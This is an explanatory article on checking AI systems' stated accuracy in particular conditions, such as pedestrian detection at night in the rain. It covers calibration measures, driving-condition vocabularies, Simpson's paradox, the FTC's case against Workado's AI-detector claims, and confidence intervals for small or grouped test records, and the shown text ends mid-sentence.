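# Whether an AI system's stated accuracy in specific conditions can be trusted

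## What it means for a system to state its accuracy in given conditions

An AI system states its accuracy in given conditions when it reports how often it succeeds at a task in those conditions, such as recognising pedestrians in heavy rain. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme on the subject in January 2019. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes a rider choosing between two self-driving cars for a trip at night in the rain. The first car reports that in those conditions it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy, and that it has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times. DARPA wrote that the rider could use this information to make an informed decision.

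DARPA did not say which car the rider should take. The higher figure comes from the shorter record, and how far that should count against it depends on sampling error. A more basic difficulty is that a car can log how many objects it has classified at night in the rain, but the log alone does not show how many of those answers were right. Somebody has to supply the true answer for each object, and the announcement does not identify who does this. A rider who hears "99% at night in the rain" therefore cannot tell whether the figure summarises a record that engineers checked case by case or is an estimate carried over from tests in dry weather.

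DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme aimed to develop learning systems that assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. Jiangying Zhou, its first manager, wanted such systems to help people decide when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it and which machine to send. DARPA issued the call for proposals on 19 February 2019. According to DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, researchers were to develop a memory of the conditions a system has met and a way to summarise its behaviour as rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". They were then to combine the two into statements of competence that a person can understand, and demonstrate the result on military platforms. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*,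 SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems won contracts worth a total of $20.9 million that September and October, for a planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations. DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, now marks the work as complete.

### Overall accuracy, accuracy in a condition, and confidence

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 objects and check every answer. The detector gets 882 of 900 right in dry daylight and 70 of 100 right at night in the rain. Its overall accuracy is 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%, but its accuracy is 98% in dry daylight and 70% at night in the rain. If it then labels a dark shape on a wet night "person" with a confidence of 0.97, that number applies only to that one answer.

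In symbols, let Y be 1 when the system succeeds and 0 when it fails, and let C be the condition. Overall accuracy is P(Y = 1). Accuracy in a condition c is P(Y = 1 | C = c), the success rate among only those cases where c holds. The two are linked by a weighted average:

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(C = c) · P(Y = 1 | C = c), summed over all conditions c.

Each condition is weighted by its share of the test, so overall accuracy depends partly on the mix of conditions in the test set. If the car moves to a place where half of its cases occur on wet nights, overall accuracy drops to 84%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A rider setting out on a wet night needs the 70% figure for that condition, because the overall figure of 95.2% would be misleading.

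The confidence of 0.97 can be consistent with the 70%. The detector might assign 0.97 to the clearest shapes and much lower numbers to the rest, and all 30 failures might be among the rest. But if it assigns about 0.97 to every object on wet nights, the test shows that its confidence in those conditions is far too high.

A *conditional accuracy claim* states how often a system succeeds at a specific task under specific conditions. An example is the claim that a detector correctly tells people from objects in 70% of cases at night in the rain. Such a claim also works as a forecast. Someone who knows only that it is night and raining can take 0.70 as the chance that the detector's next answer will be right. Evaluators can therefore judge the claim with methods that meteorologists and statisticians developed for rain forecasts.

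### Calibration and discrimination

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other probability he uses. A calibration curve plots the observed proportion against the stated probability, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal. For an AI system, the event is its own success. If p is the stated probability and Y = 1 when the system succeeds, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | p = q) = q for every value q the system uses. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) defines perfect calibration this way.

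Dawid pointed out a practical advantage of this definition, which is that nobody has to settle the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. We can gather the days that got the same forecast and count how many were wet. Similarly, nobody has to settle the "true" probability that a detector is right on a particular wet night, because we can count how often it was right across nights with the same stated accuracy.

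Calibration is a modest requirement, however. Dawid noted that a forecaster could meet it by giving the long-term frequency of rain as his forecast every day. His forecasts would not distinguish wet days from dry ones, so they would lack *discrimination*, the ability of stated probabilities to separate the cases that will succeed from those that will fail.

An example with six cases shows that a system can have either property without the other. Three invented systems each state a probability of success before attempting the same six objects, one per case. All three succeed on cases 1, 2 and 4 and fail on the others.

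| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | success | success | failure | success | failure | failure |
| System A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| System C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

System A is perfectly calibrated on these cases, since half of them succeed, but it has no discrimination. System B discriminates perfectly because it gave every success 0.65 and every failure 0.55. Its calibration is poor, since calibrated numbers would have been 1 and 0. System C is closer to what engineers usually see. Two in three cases with its higher number succeeded, compared with one in three with its lower number, and both numbers are too high.

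Calibration on average can also hide errors that matter in a particular condition. Suppose the detector from the 1,000-object test states 95.2% every time. It is calibrated over the whole test, but on wet nights it overstates its accuracy by 25 percentage points. Slight understatements in daylight, which are nine times as common, offset this error in the average. A system is *calibrated by condition* only if its stated probabilities match the success rate within each named condition.

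In Dawid's general treatment, a forecaster's probabilities can be checked on any subset of days, provided that someone could have picked each day before knowing its outcome. Otherwise a critic could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look inaccurate. In one of his examples, put in terms of weather, a forecaster assumes that each day's rain is independent of the last and states roughly the share of wet days so far. His forecasts settle at the long-run rate and pass the ordinary check. But if rain tends to follow rain, they fail a check limited to days that come after a wet day.

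*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) measured a classifier's calibration separately on each held-out group of images, then averaged the results. Pooling groups with different rates of disease would have let overestimates in one group cancel out underestimates in another.

### Three ways to score stated probabilities

The oldest of the three measures is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

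Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zero is perfect and lower is better. For System C the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to 1.71, and dividing by six gives 0.285. Nearly half of the total comes from case 3, where the system stated 0.90 and failed. System A, which states 0.50 every time, scores 0.25. So on these six cases a system with some real discrimination does worse than one with none, because overconfidence costs it more than discrimination earns.

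Glenn W. Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to deal with forecasters who "played the system" by shading their forecasts to suit the scoring method. If the true chance of success is q and the system states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q, so shading the forecast makes the expected score worse. The second term depends only on the difficulty of the case, and is about 0.02 where the system succeeds 98% of the time and 0.21 where it succeeds 70% of the time. A worse Brier score at night in the rain than in daylight therefore does not show that the stated probabilities are further from the true chances of success there.

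Brier's original score, which appears in older papers, adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used today. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time, which was how often it rained in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts cases into groups, or bins, of similar stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

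ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | success rate in bin b − average stated probability in bin b |

System C has two groups of three. At 0.90 the success rate is 0.667, a gap of 0.233, and at 0.60 it is 0.333, a gap of 0.267. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. Guo and colleagues credit the measure to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015).

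ECE has two weaknesses. First, it gives a perfect score to systems like A. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a classifier that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, although it cannot recognise a dog. Second, the result depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, System B's two stated probabilities fall into different bins and its ECE is 0.45. With four bins, the same six cases all fall into one, where the average stated probability is 0.60 and the success rate is 0.50, so the ECE is only 0.10.

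The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), named after a graph used in signal detection, measures discrimination. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains it to radiologists as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a system's statements about itself, successes replace the diseased patients and failures replace the healthy ones. The calculation pairs every success with every failure and scores each pair 1 if the system gave the success the higher probability, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average score over all pairs, and guessing gives 0.5.

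System C has three successes and three failures, so there are nine pairs of one success and one failure. The two successes at 0.90 each tie with the failure at 0.90 and rank above the two failures at 0.60, for 2½ points each. The success at 0.60 ranks below the failure at 0.90 and ties with the other two, for 1 point. The total is 6 out of 9, or 0.67. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the result was 0.893.

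The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it cannot detect overconfidence. Halving every probability a system states would leave the AUROC unchanged. The table compares the three measures, using ten bins for the ECE. It also includes a version of System C that states two-thirds instead of 0.90 and one-third instead of 0.60.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (always 0.50) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
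| System B (0.65 or 0.55) | 0.213 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| System C (0.90 or 0.60) | 0.285 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| System C, corrected | 0.222 | 0 | 0.67 |

The correction fixes System C's calibration but doesn't change its discrimination. The idea of transforming a poorly calibrated forecaster's numbers before using them goes back at least to 1958, according to Dawid. Here the new numbers come from the same six outcomes used to score them, so the ECE was certain to be zero. Only new cases could show whether the correction holds. A similar correction can't help System A, because it gives every case the same number.

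Accuracy at the task is separate from calibration, but a system can have both. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared leading image classifiers and found that some families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

### Plausible claims and calibrated claims

A claim is plausible, in the sense used here, when a well-informed stranger could have made it without any measurement of the system. "I do worse in fog" is such a claim. Anyone who knows that fog scatters light and reduces contrast, and that most driving systems use cameras, could infer it. The claim is probably true, but it would be just as true of a competitor's car, and the rider can't tell from it whether accuracy falls from 98% to 96% or to 60%. General knowledge can also mislead people about a particular machine. A car that relies on lidar, which supplies its own light, may lose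 much less accuracy in the dark than a human driver would expect.

A calibrated claim about accuracy is based on measured results, so it would have been different if the results had been different. A claim can sound plausible without that basis. A system could say "I do worse in fog" even if nobody had run any tests, and "about 80% in fog" may also be a guess. If a detector's record shows more errors in low sun than in light rain, the calibrated claim is that it does better in rain, even if that seems odd to a passenger.

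*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper on self-confidence in autonomous machines, distinguishes an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency and warns that high self-confidence is not evidence that the self-assessment is valid. The indicators that might catch unwarranted confidence rely largely on the agent's own model of the task, which may be wrong. Four decades earlier, Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will turn out to be well calibrated, whatever his record so far. Dawid found this troubling for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure. An AI system's claims about its own accuracy therefore have to be checked against recorded outcomes.

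DARPA's programme asked for such checks. According to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, its metrics included coverage (whether the system captures every influence on its competency), correctness (whether it correctly identifies the effect of each influence), fidelity (whether it accurately predicts its level of competency) and reliability (whether it then performs at the level it stated). Fidelity is the closest to calibration, and *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), a paper from inside the programme, scored it with the Brier score. The statement "I do worse in fog" would score some points for coverage, since fog is a real influence, and perhaps some for correctness, since it gets the direction of the effect right. It could not be scored for fidelity, because it gives no rate to compare with outcomes.

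## Wording the claim and choosing the conditions

Adding a rate to a claim does not make it checkable. Two engineers who set out to test "88% accurate in rain" could choose different tasks, count successes differently and drive in different rain, and both could report an honest result. A checkable claim has to fix seven things:

- the task
- what counts as success
- the condition, with measurable limits
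- the mix of cases inside the condition
- the software version
- the number of test cases
- an interval showing how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the measured one

### Rewriting "works well in rain"

Suppose a manufacturer says its pedestrian detector "works well in rain". "Works" could mean detecting a person, distinguishing a person from a bollard, or predicting where the person will walk. The manufacturer decides it means detecting people in or near the car's path.

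Next, the manufacturer has to define success. Even a poor detector will mark a person a few metres from the bumper, so the manufacturer counts a success only if the detector marks the pedestrian while the car is at least 50 metres away. In 400 recorded encounters, the detector might mark 388 pedestrians at some point (97%) but only 352 at 50 metres or more (88%). Neither figure includes false alarms. The false-alarm rate needs a separate claim, because a detector that marked every shadow as a person would score 100%.

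The manufacturer then defines "rain" as rainfall of 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres per hour, averaged over one minute at a roadside gauge. Because it tested only after dark, it also requires the sun to be at least 6 degrees below the horizon. Anyone with the gauge record, the time and the place can now decide whether an encounter belongs in the test without knowing whether the detector succeeded.

Across the 400 encounters, the detector succeeded in 276 of 300 on lit roads (92%) and 76 of 100 on unlit roads (76%). The overall rate of 88% therefore reflects a mix of three lit encounters to one unlit. Someone driving on unlit country roads should expect a success rate nearer 76%.

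A software update can raise or lower accuracy, so the claim also names the version and the sensors. Finally, 352 successes in 400 independent encounters give a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 91%. The finished claim reads:

> Version 4.2 of the detector, using the standard front camera, marks a pedestrian in or near the car's path at 50 metres or more in 88% of encounters (95% interval 84% to 91%). This figure applies in rain of 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h (one-minute average at a roadside gauge) with the sun at least 6 degrees below the horizon. We tested 400 encounters, and the detector succeeded in 92% of the 300 on lit roads and 76% of the 100 on unlit roads.

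This is a much worse advertisement than "works well in rain", but another tester could show that it is wrong.

### Standard vocabularies for driving conditions

Manufacturers can start from the standard vocabularies engineers already use to describe an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which they design an automated driving system. Khastgir (2020) set one out in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which published it as PAS 1883. Its three main branches are scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). The International Organization for Standardization drew on it for its standard ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) then reissued PAS 1883 as a guide to that standard.

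ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the system will meet where its owner deploys it, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around it now. An accuracy claim needs all three. The design domain gives the range of conditions the claims should cover, the target domain gives the mix of cases to expect, and the current domain determines which claim applies now.

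Neither standard attaches a success rate to a condition. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that the lists in both standards are misnamed, because they describe operating environments in general and not the design domain of any one system. A design domain that includes rain up to 10 mm/h shows what the designers intended, not how often the system succeeds in such rain.

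The vocabularies do help with conditions that a claim leaves out. The finished claim above does not mention fog, so it is unclear whether it covers a wet, foggy night. OpenODD, a format for design domains from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), has two modes. As *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains, the restrictive mode excludes everything the author has not specified, and the permissive mode includes it. The restrictive mode is safer for an accuracy claim, because under the permissive mode a manufacturer that forgot to mention fog would be claiming 88% accuracy in fog even if it had never tested there.

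If engineers write the limits in a form that software can read, a program can sort the test cases. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses a configuration language for this. Its requirements include checking whether a test scenario stays within the limits as it runs, and generating new test cases that fit them. The paper does not cover permissive definitions.

A condition written in a standard vocabulary can still be too vague to check. One of Khastgir's own examples describes an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", and two testers could easily disagree about what counts as small. It also allows rain up to 10 mm/h but omits the measurement period, although the specification requires both the period and the area.

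### Measuring how severe a condition is

The period matters because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Words such as "heavy" are also ambiguous because official scales define them differently. The table compares the classes that Khastgir suggests with those of iHydro Sarawak (2026), a rainfall-monitoring site for the Malaysian state of Sarawak.

| Class | PAS 1883 (mm/h) | Sarawak (mm in one hour) |
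|---|---|---|
| Light | below 2.5 | 0.5–10 |
| Moderate | 2.5–7.6 | 11–30 |
| Heavy | 7.6–50 | 31–60 |
| Violent (PAS 1883) or very heavy (Sarawak) | 50–100 | above 60 |
| Cloudburst | above 100 | no such class |

A shower that falls at 60 mm/h for ten minutes in an otherwise dry hour leaves 10 mm of water. On the PAS 1883 scale, it is violent rain if the gauge averages over a minute and heavy rain if it averages over the hour. On the Sarawak scale, it is light rain. A detector that failed throughout the shower could still have a good record in "light rain", depending on which scale the claim uses.

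For fog the usual measure is a distance. The *meteorological optical range* is the length of air that reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog, the share of light that survives a distance d is therefore

share = 0.05^(d / V)

where V is the optical range and both distances are in metres. If V is 500 metres, 74% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. If V is 100 metres, only 22% does. Both are fog in everyday speech, but a camera has a far harder job in one than in the other, so "80% in fog" means little without V.

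The measure also has to suit the sensor. Khastgir warns that visibility relates to human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible wavelengths. Fog with an optical range of 100 metres may affect a radar very differently from a camera, so a claim about radar accuracy may need another scale. Khastgir found no good physical scale for snow, because snowfall rates are hard to measure and most of the harm may come from snow building up on surfaces. PAS 1883 therefore classes snow by how far a person can see, with more than 1 km for light snow and less than 0.5 km for heavy.

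Even "night" needs a careful definition. PAS 1883 puts daytime above 2,000 lux and night below 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between. A street with working lamps usually gets more than 1 lux, so at midnight it would count as low-ambient lighting, the same as dusk. The claim about the pedestrian detector therefore defines darkness by the position of the sun and counts lit and unlit roads separately.

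### Finding conditions from failures

A standard vocabulary contains only the conditions that people thought to include. *Slice discovery* instead starts from the system's failures. Its aim is to find slices, or groups of cases with something in common, where the system does badly.

Engineers first run the system on test cases with known answers and mark each result as a success or a failure. A neural network then turns each case into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar cases get similar lists. A program searches for clusters of similar cases with a high failure rate, and a person looks through each cluster to work out what its members share. (Topic models, which sort records into recurring types, can also propose conditions.)

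Suppose that one cluster of failures in the rain tests consists mostly of people under umbrellas. An umbrella hides the head and shoulders, which would explain the failures. PAS 1883 has no attribute for umbrellas, and the engineers could not have found this weakness in their detector from a weather scale alone.

The engineers still don't have a result they can publish, because if a program searches through enough clusters, some will look bad by luck. If the true failure rate is 10% everywhere and the program checks 200 separate groups of 50 cases, we should expect about five groups to show a failure rate of 20% or more. The engineers therefore have to write down a rule for what counts as a person under an umbrella, collect new cases that fit it, and measure the failure rate on those.

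Another problem with the umbrella slice is that a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will often fail to detect the umbrella too, so it may not be able to identify when the condition applies. The slice may therefore not meet Dawid's requirement that someone could pick the cases before knowing their outcomes. It can help engineers decide what training data to collect, but a claim for riders would need a condition the car can establish without detecting the pedestrian, such as rain on a busy shopping street.

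### Coarse and fine conditions

A coarse condition such as "rain" is easy to understand, covers many test cases, and makes systems easier to compare. Because the ISO 34503 standard is so detailed, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposes a simpler scheme for the press and regulators as well as engineers. One letter marks systems that need dry conditions, another those that can also handle rain and wet roads but not frost, and a third those that can handle fog.

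But a coarse condition commits a system's makers to a lot. Under PAS 1883, anyone who defines a design domain at a high level has to comply with everything beneath that level, including parts they did not mention. A system whose makers list "rainfall" without a limit has to handle a cloudburst. If we read accuracy claims the same way, "95% in rain" covers rain of 100 mm/h, even if the system was tested only in drizzle.

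Narrowly defined conditions give users more information about the trip they are about to make, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six levels of rain (dry weather plus the five rain classes), three levels of light and the seven types of drivable area in PAS 1883 give 126 combinations, and adding four bands of fog would raise that to 504. Many of these combinations would have few test cases or none.

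Engineers need to test conditions in combination because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. A detector might lose 2 percentage points of accuracy in rain by day and 3 on dry nights, but 20 on wet nights, when headlights reflect off the road. For this reason, Khastgir tells developers to consider combinations of weather, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

A sensible approach is to split a condition only where accuracy changes enough to affect someone's decision. If the detector succeeds 97% of the time in light rain and 96% in moderate rain, merging the two makes almost no difference to a rider. The difference between 92% on lit roads and 76% on unlit ones could change which route the rider takes, so lit and unlit roads warrant separate claims. Whoever makes the split also needs a way to tell which side a case falls on. A rainfall boundary of 7.6 mm/h, for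 example, is of little use if the car can only distinguish wet from dry.

### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Merging conditions can do more than blur a figure. It can make the better of two systems look worse. Suppose that two manufacturers test their detectors by day and by night:

| | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Share of tests by day / at night | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
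| System A | 98% | 80% | 90% / 10% | 96.2% |
| System B | 99% | 85% | 50% / 50% | 92% |

As in the earlier 1,000-object test, each overall figure weights the conditions by their share of the tests (for System A, 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%). System B is better both by day and at night, but its overall accuracy is 4.2 percentage points lower because its manufacturer ran half of the tests at night, when both systems do worse. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A buyer who compared only the overall figures would choose the worse system, and a manufacturer could get a high figure by testing mostly in daylight.

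The remedy is to score both systems on the same mix of day and night cases. If 90% of cases occur by day, System B scores 97.6% and System A 96.2%. With an even split, System B scores 92% and System A 89%. The best mix is the one the buyer will encounter, which someone has to measure. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists such measurement among the purposes of OpenODD, which should let engineers quantify how often a system is exposed to particular conditions.

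The same thing can happen inside a condition. Suppose that System A's night tests took place mostly on unlit roads and System B's mostly on lit ones:

| | Accuracy on lit roads | Accuracy on unlit roads | Share of night tests on lit / unlit roads | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 92% | 77% | 20% / 80% | 80% |
| System B | 89% | 69% | 80% / 20% | 85% |

Now System A is better on both kinds of road, and System B's advantage at night came from easier tests. A further split, perhaps by rain, could reverse the order again. No list of conditions can rule this out completely, so a claim has to report the mix of cases within its condition as well as the condition itself. When comparing two systems, running both on the same cases is better still.

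### A claim that lost its condition

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case over an accuracy claim that was advertised without the condition it applied to. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the tool could do this with 98.3% accuracy for text from "ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, GPT-4, and more", and that its training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

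Two students in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and they put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, reports 98.2% accuracy for this type of detector on research abstracts. The heading above the result labels it "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Workado advertised a similar figure without that label. Its customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and Workado ran no tests of its own on such text.

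The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, but it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC did not always distinguish between these two measures. In its press release announcing the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss".

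The comparison with a coin leaves out the model's accuracy on human texts, which we can estimate. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then mislabel about 4% of human texts as AI, compared with half if the labels were chosen by coin toss. On the same assumption, its accuracy would be about 92% on a set of texts that was nine-tenths human and about 57% on one that was nine-tenths AI. The claim "74.5% on non-academic text" is therefore incomplete without the proportions of human and AI texts.

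The FTC issued its final order on 21 August 2025, and Workado agreed to it without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and qualified people must have gathered and assessed it objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

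The order also requires Workado to keep records, several of which match the parts of a checkable claim. These include the test data and their source, the share of each class of text, the reasons for choosing the measures, and any steps taken to keep training texts out of the test. Workado must also record why it thinks the test data suit the "expected use cases". Anyone writing that record in 2023 would have had trouble explaining why research abstracts could stand in for marketing copy. The company must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims.

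The order leaves the testing to Workado. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent tests, but the FTC replied that the duty to hold sufficient evidence was enough. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), an earlier FTC description of the order, included a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that duty, so Workado has to show its evidence to the FTC on request but not to its customers.

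## How many test cases each condition needs

The FTC's order requires Workado to hold evidence of sufficient quantity but doesn't specify a number. The number of test cases needed depends on the accuracy claimed and on how much the cases repeat one another. The two cars DARPA described illustrate both effects. Suppose the first car was right in 900 of 1,000 runs at night in the rain, and the second in 99 of 100.

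### The exact interval for the two cars

A car that was right 99 times in 100 might have a true accuracy of 97% and some good luck. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives the range of true accuracies that fit the record reasonably well. For k successes in n independent runs, the lower end L and the upper end U of a 95% interval solve two equations:

P(k or more successes, if the true accuracy is L) = 0.025

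P(k or fewer successes, if the true accuracy is U) = 0.025

For the second car, "99 or more" means either 100 successes or exactly 99, so the first equation becomes L¹⁰⁰ + 100 · L⁹⁹ · (1 − L) = 0.025. The solution is L = 0.946. The second car's interval is 94.6% to nearly 100%, and the first car's is 88.0% to 91.8%.

If the runs are independent, the rider should take the second car. Its record is a tenth as long, but the lower end of its interval is still almost 3 percentage points above the upper end of the first car's.

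Many evaluators use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For the second car this gives 97.0% to 101.0%. The lower limit is too optimistic, and the upper limit is impossible because it exceeds 100%. For a car with a perfect record, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the shortcut on simulated evaluations of language models, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the data (the bootstrap) also contained it less than 95% of the time.

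They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older approximation that works better in small samples, or a Bayesian interval based on the starting assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice. The table compares the four methods on two records.

| Method | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 97.0% to 101.0% | 100% to 100% |
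| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 94.6% to 99.97% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Wilson | 94.6% to 99.8% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 94.6% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

A rider cares most about the lower end of the interval, where the last three methods almost agree. Averaging over all possible accuracies hides a weakness in the Wilson interval. If a car's true accuracy is 99.83%, its Wilson interval after 100 runs will contain that figure only about 84% of the time. When the interval misses, it understates the car's accuracy, which is safer than overstating it.

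Dividing even a large test by condition or topic can leave small samples. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three.

### Runs from the same night

So far the calculation has treated the 100 runs as independent. But suppose the second car made them on five nights, 20 runs a night. Runs on the same night share the rain, the road and perhaps a dirty lens, so if one goes well, the others probably will too.

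Statisticians measure this likeness with the within-night correlation ρ, which is 0 if the runs on a night are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m runs a night, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The formula uses m − 1 because each run overlaps with the m − 1 others from its night. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing the 100 runs by 6.7 gives an *effective sample size* of about 15, meaning the record carries about as much information as 15 independent runs.

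The car's actual record of 99% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 15, so we round up to 15 out of 15, which favors the car. The lower end of the exact interval, L, then satisfies L¹⁵ = 0.025, which gives 78%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, always assuming a perfect record.

| Within-night correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Lower end of interval |
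|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 96.4% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 51 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34 | 89.7% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 78.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 47.8% |

The rider's choice is now much harder, because the second car's interval runs from 78% to 100% and includes everything the first car might plausibly achieve. The first car's runs were also grouped by night. If it made 20 runs on each of 50 nights, with the same correlation, its effective sample size is about 149 and its interval is roughly 84% to 94%. If it made 100 runs on each of ten nights, its effective sample size is only about 33.

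With the first car tested on 50 nights, the better choice depends on what the rider wants. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely gives the second car a 94% chance of being right next time and the first car 89%. A rider who only wants the better odds tonight can still take the second car. But even taking its record of 15 out of 15 at face value, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that its true accuracy is below 90%. A rider who has to rule out an accuracy below 80% should take the first car. DARPA's rider would need to know the number of nights as well as the number of runs.

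Engineers can't learn the correlation from the second car's own record. It contains one failure, and the standard estimate of ρ from one night of 19 successes and four nights of 20 is exactly zero. A common correction for grouped data, the clustered standard error, wrongly narrows the shortcut interval here from about ±2.0 percentage points to ±1.8. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction generally gave poor coverage in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group reached the right coverage at every sample size. But that model needs a starting assumption about how much groups differ, and with five nights and one failure, the assumption would largely determine the answer. Engineers would do better to estimate the correlation from a longer record of similar nights.

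Evaluators of language models face the same choice between describing the cases they have and predicting new ones. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals because they account for the chance involved in which questions the test included. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The rider needs generalised accuracy because tonight isn't one of the five nights in the record.

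### Supporting 99% in every condition

How many runs would it take to support a claim of at least 99%? Suppose the true accuracy is only 99%. The chance of n independent successes in a row is then 0.99ⁿ, and it is smaller still for any worse car. To have 95% confidence in the claim, we need a record that such a car would produce no more than 5% of the time:

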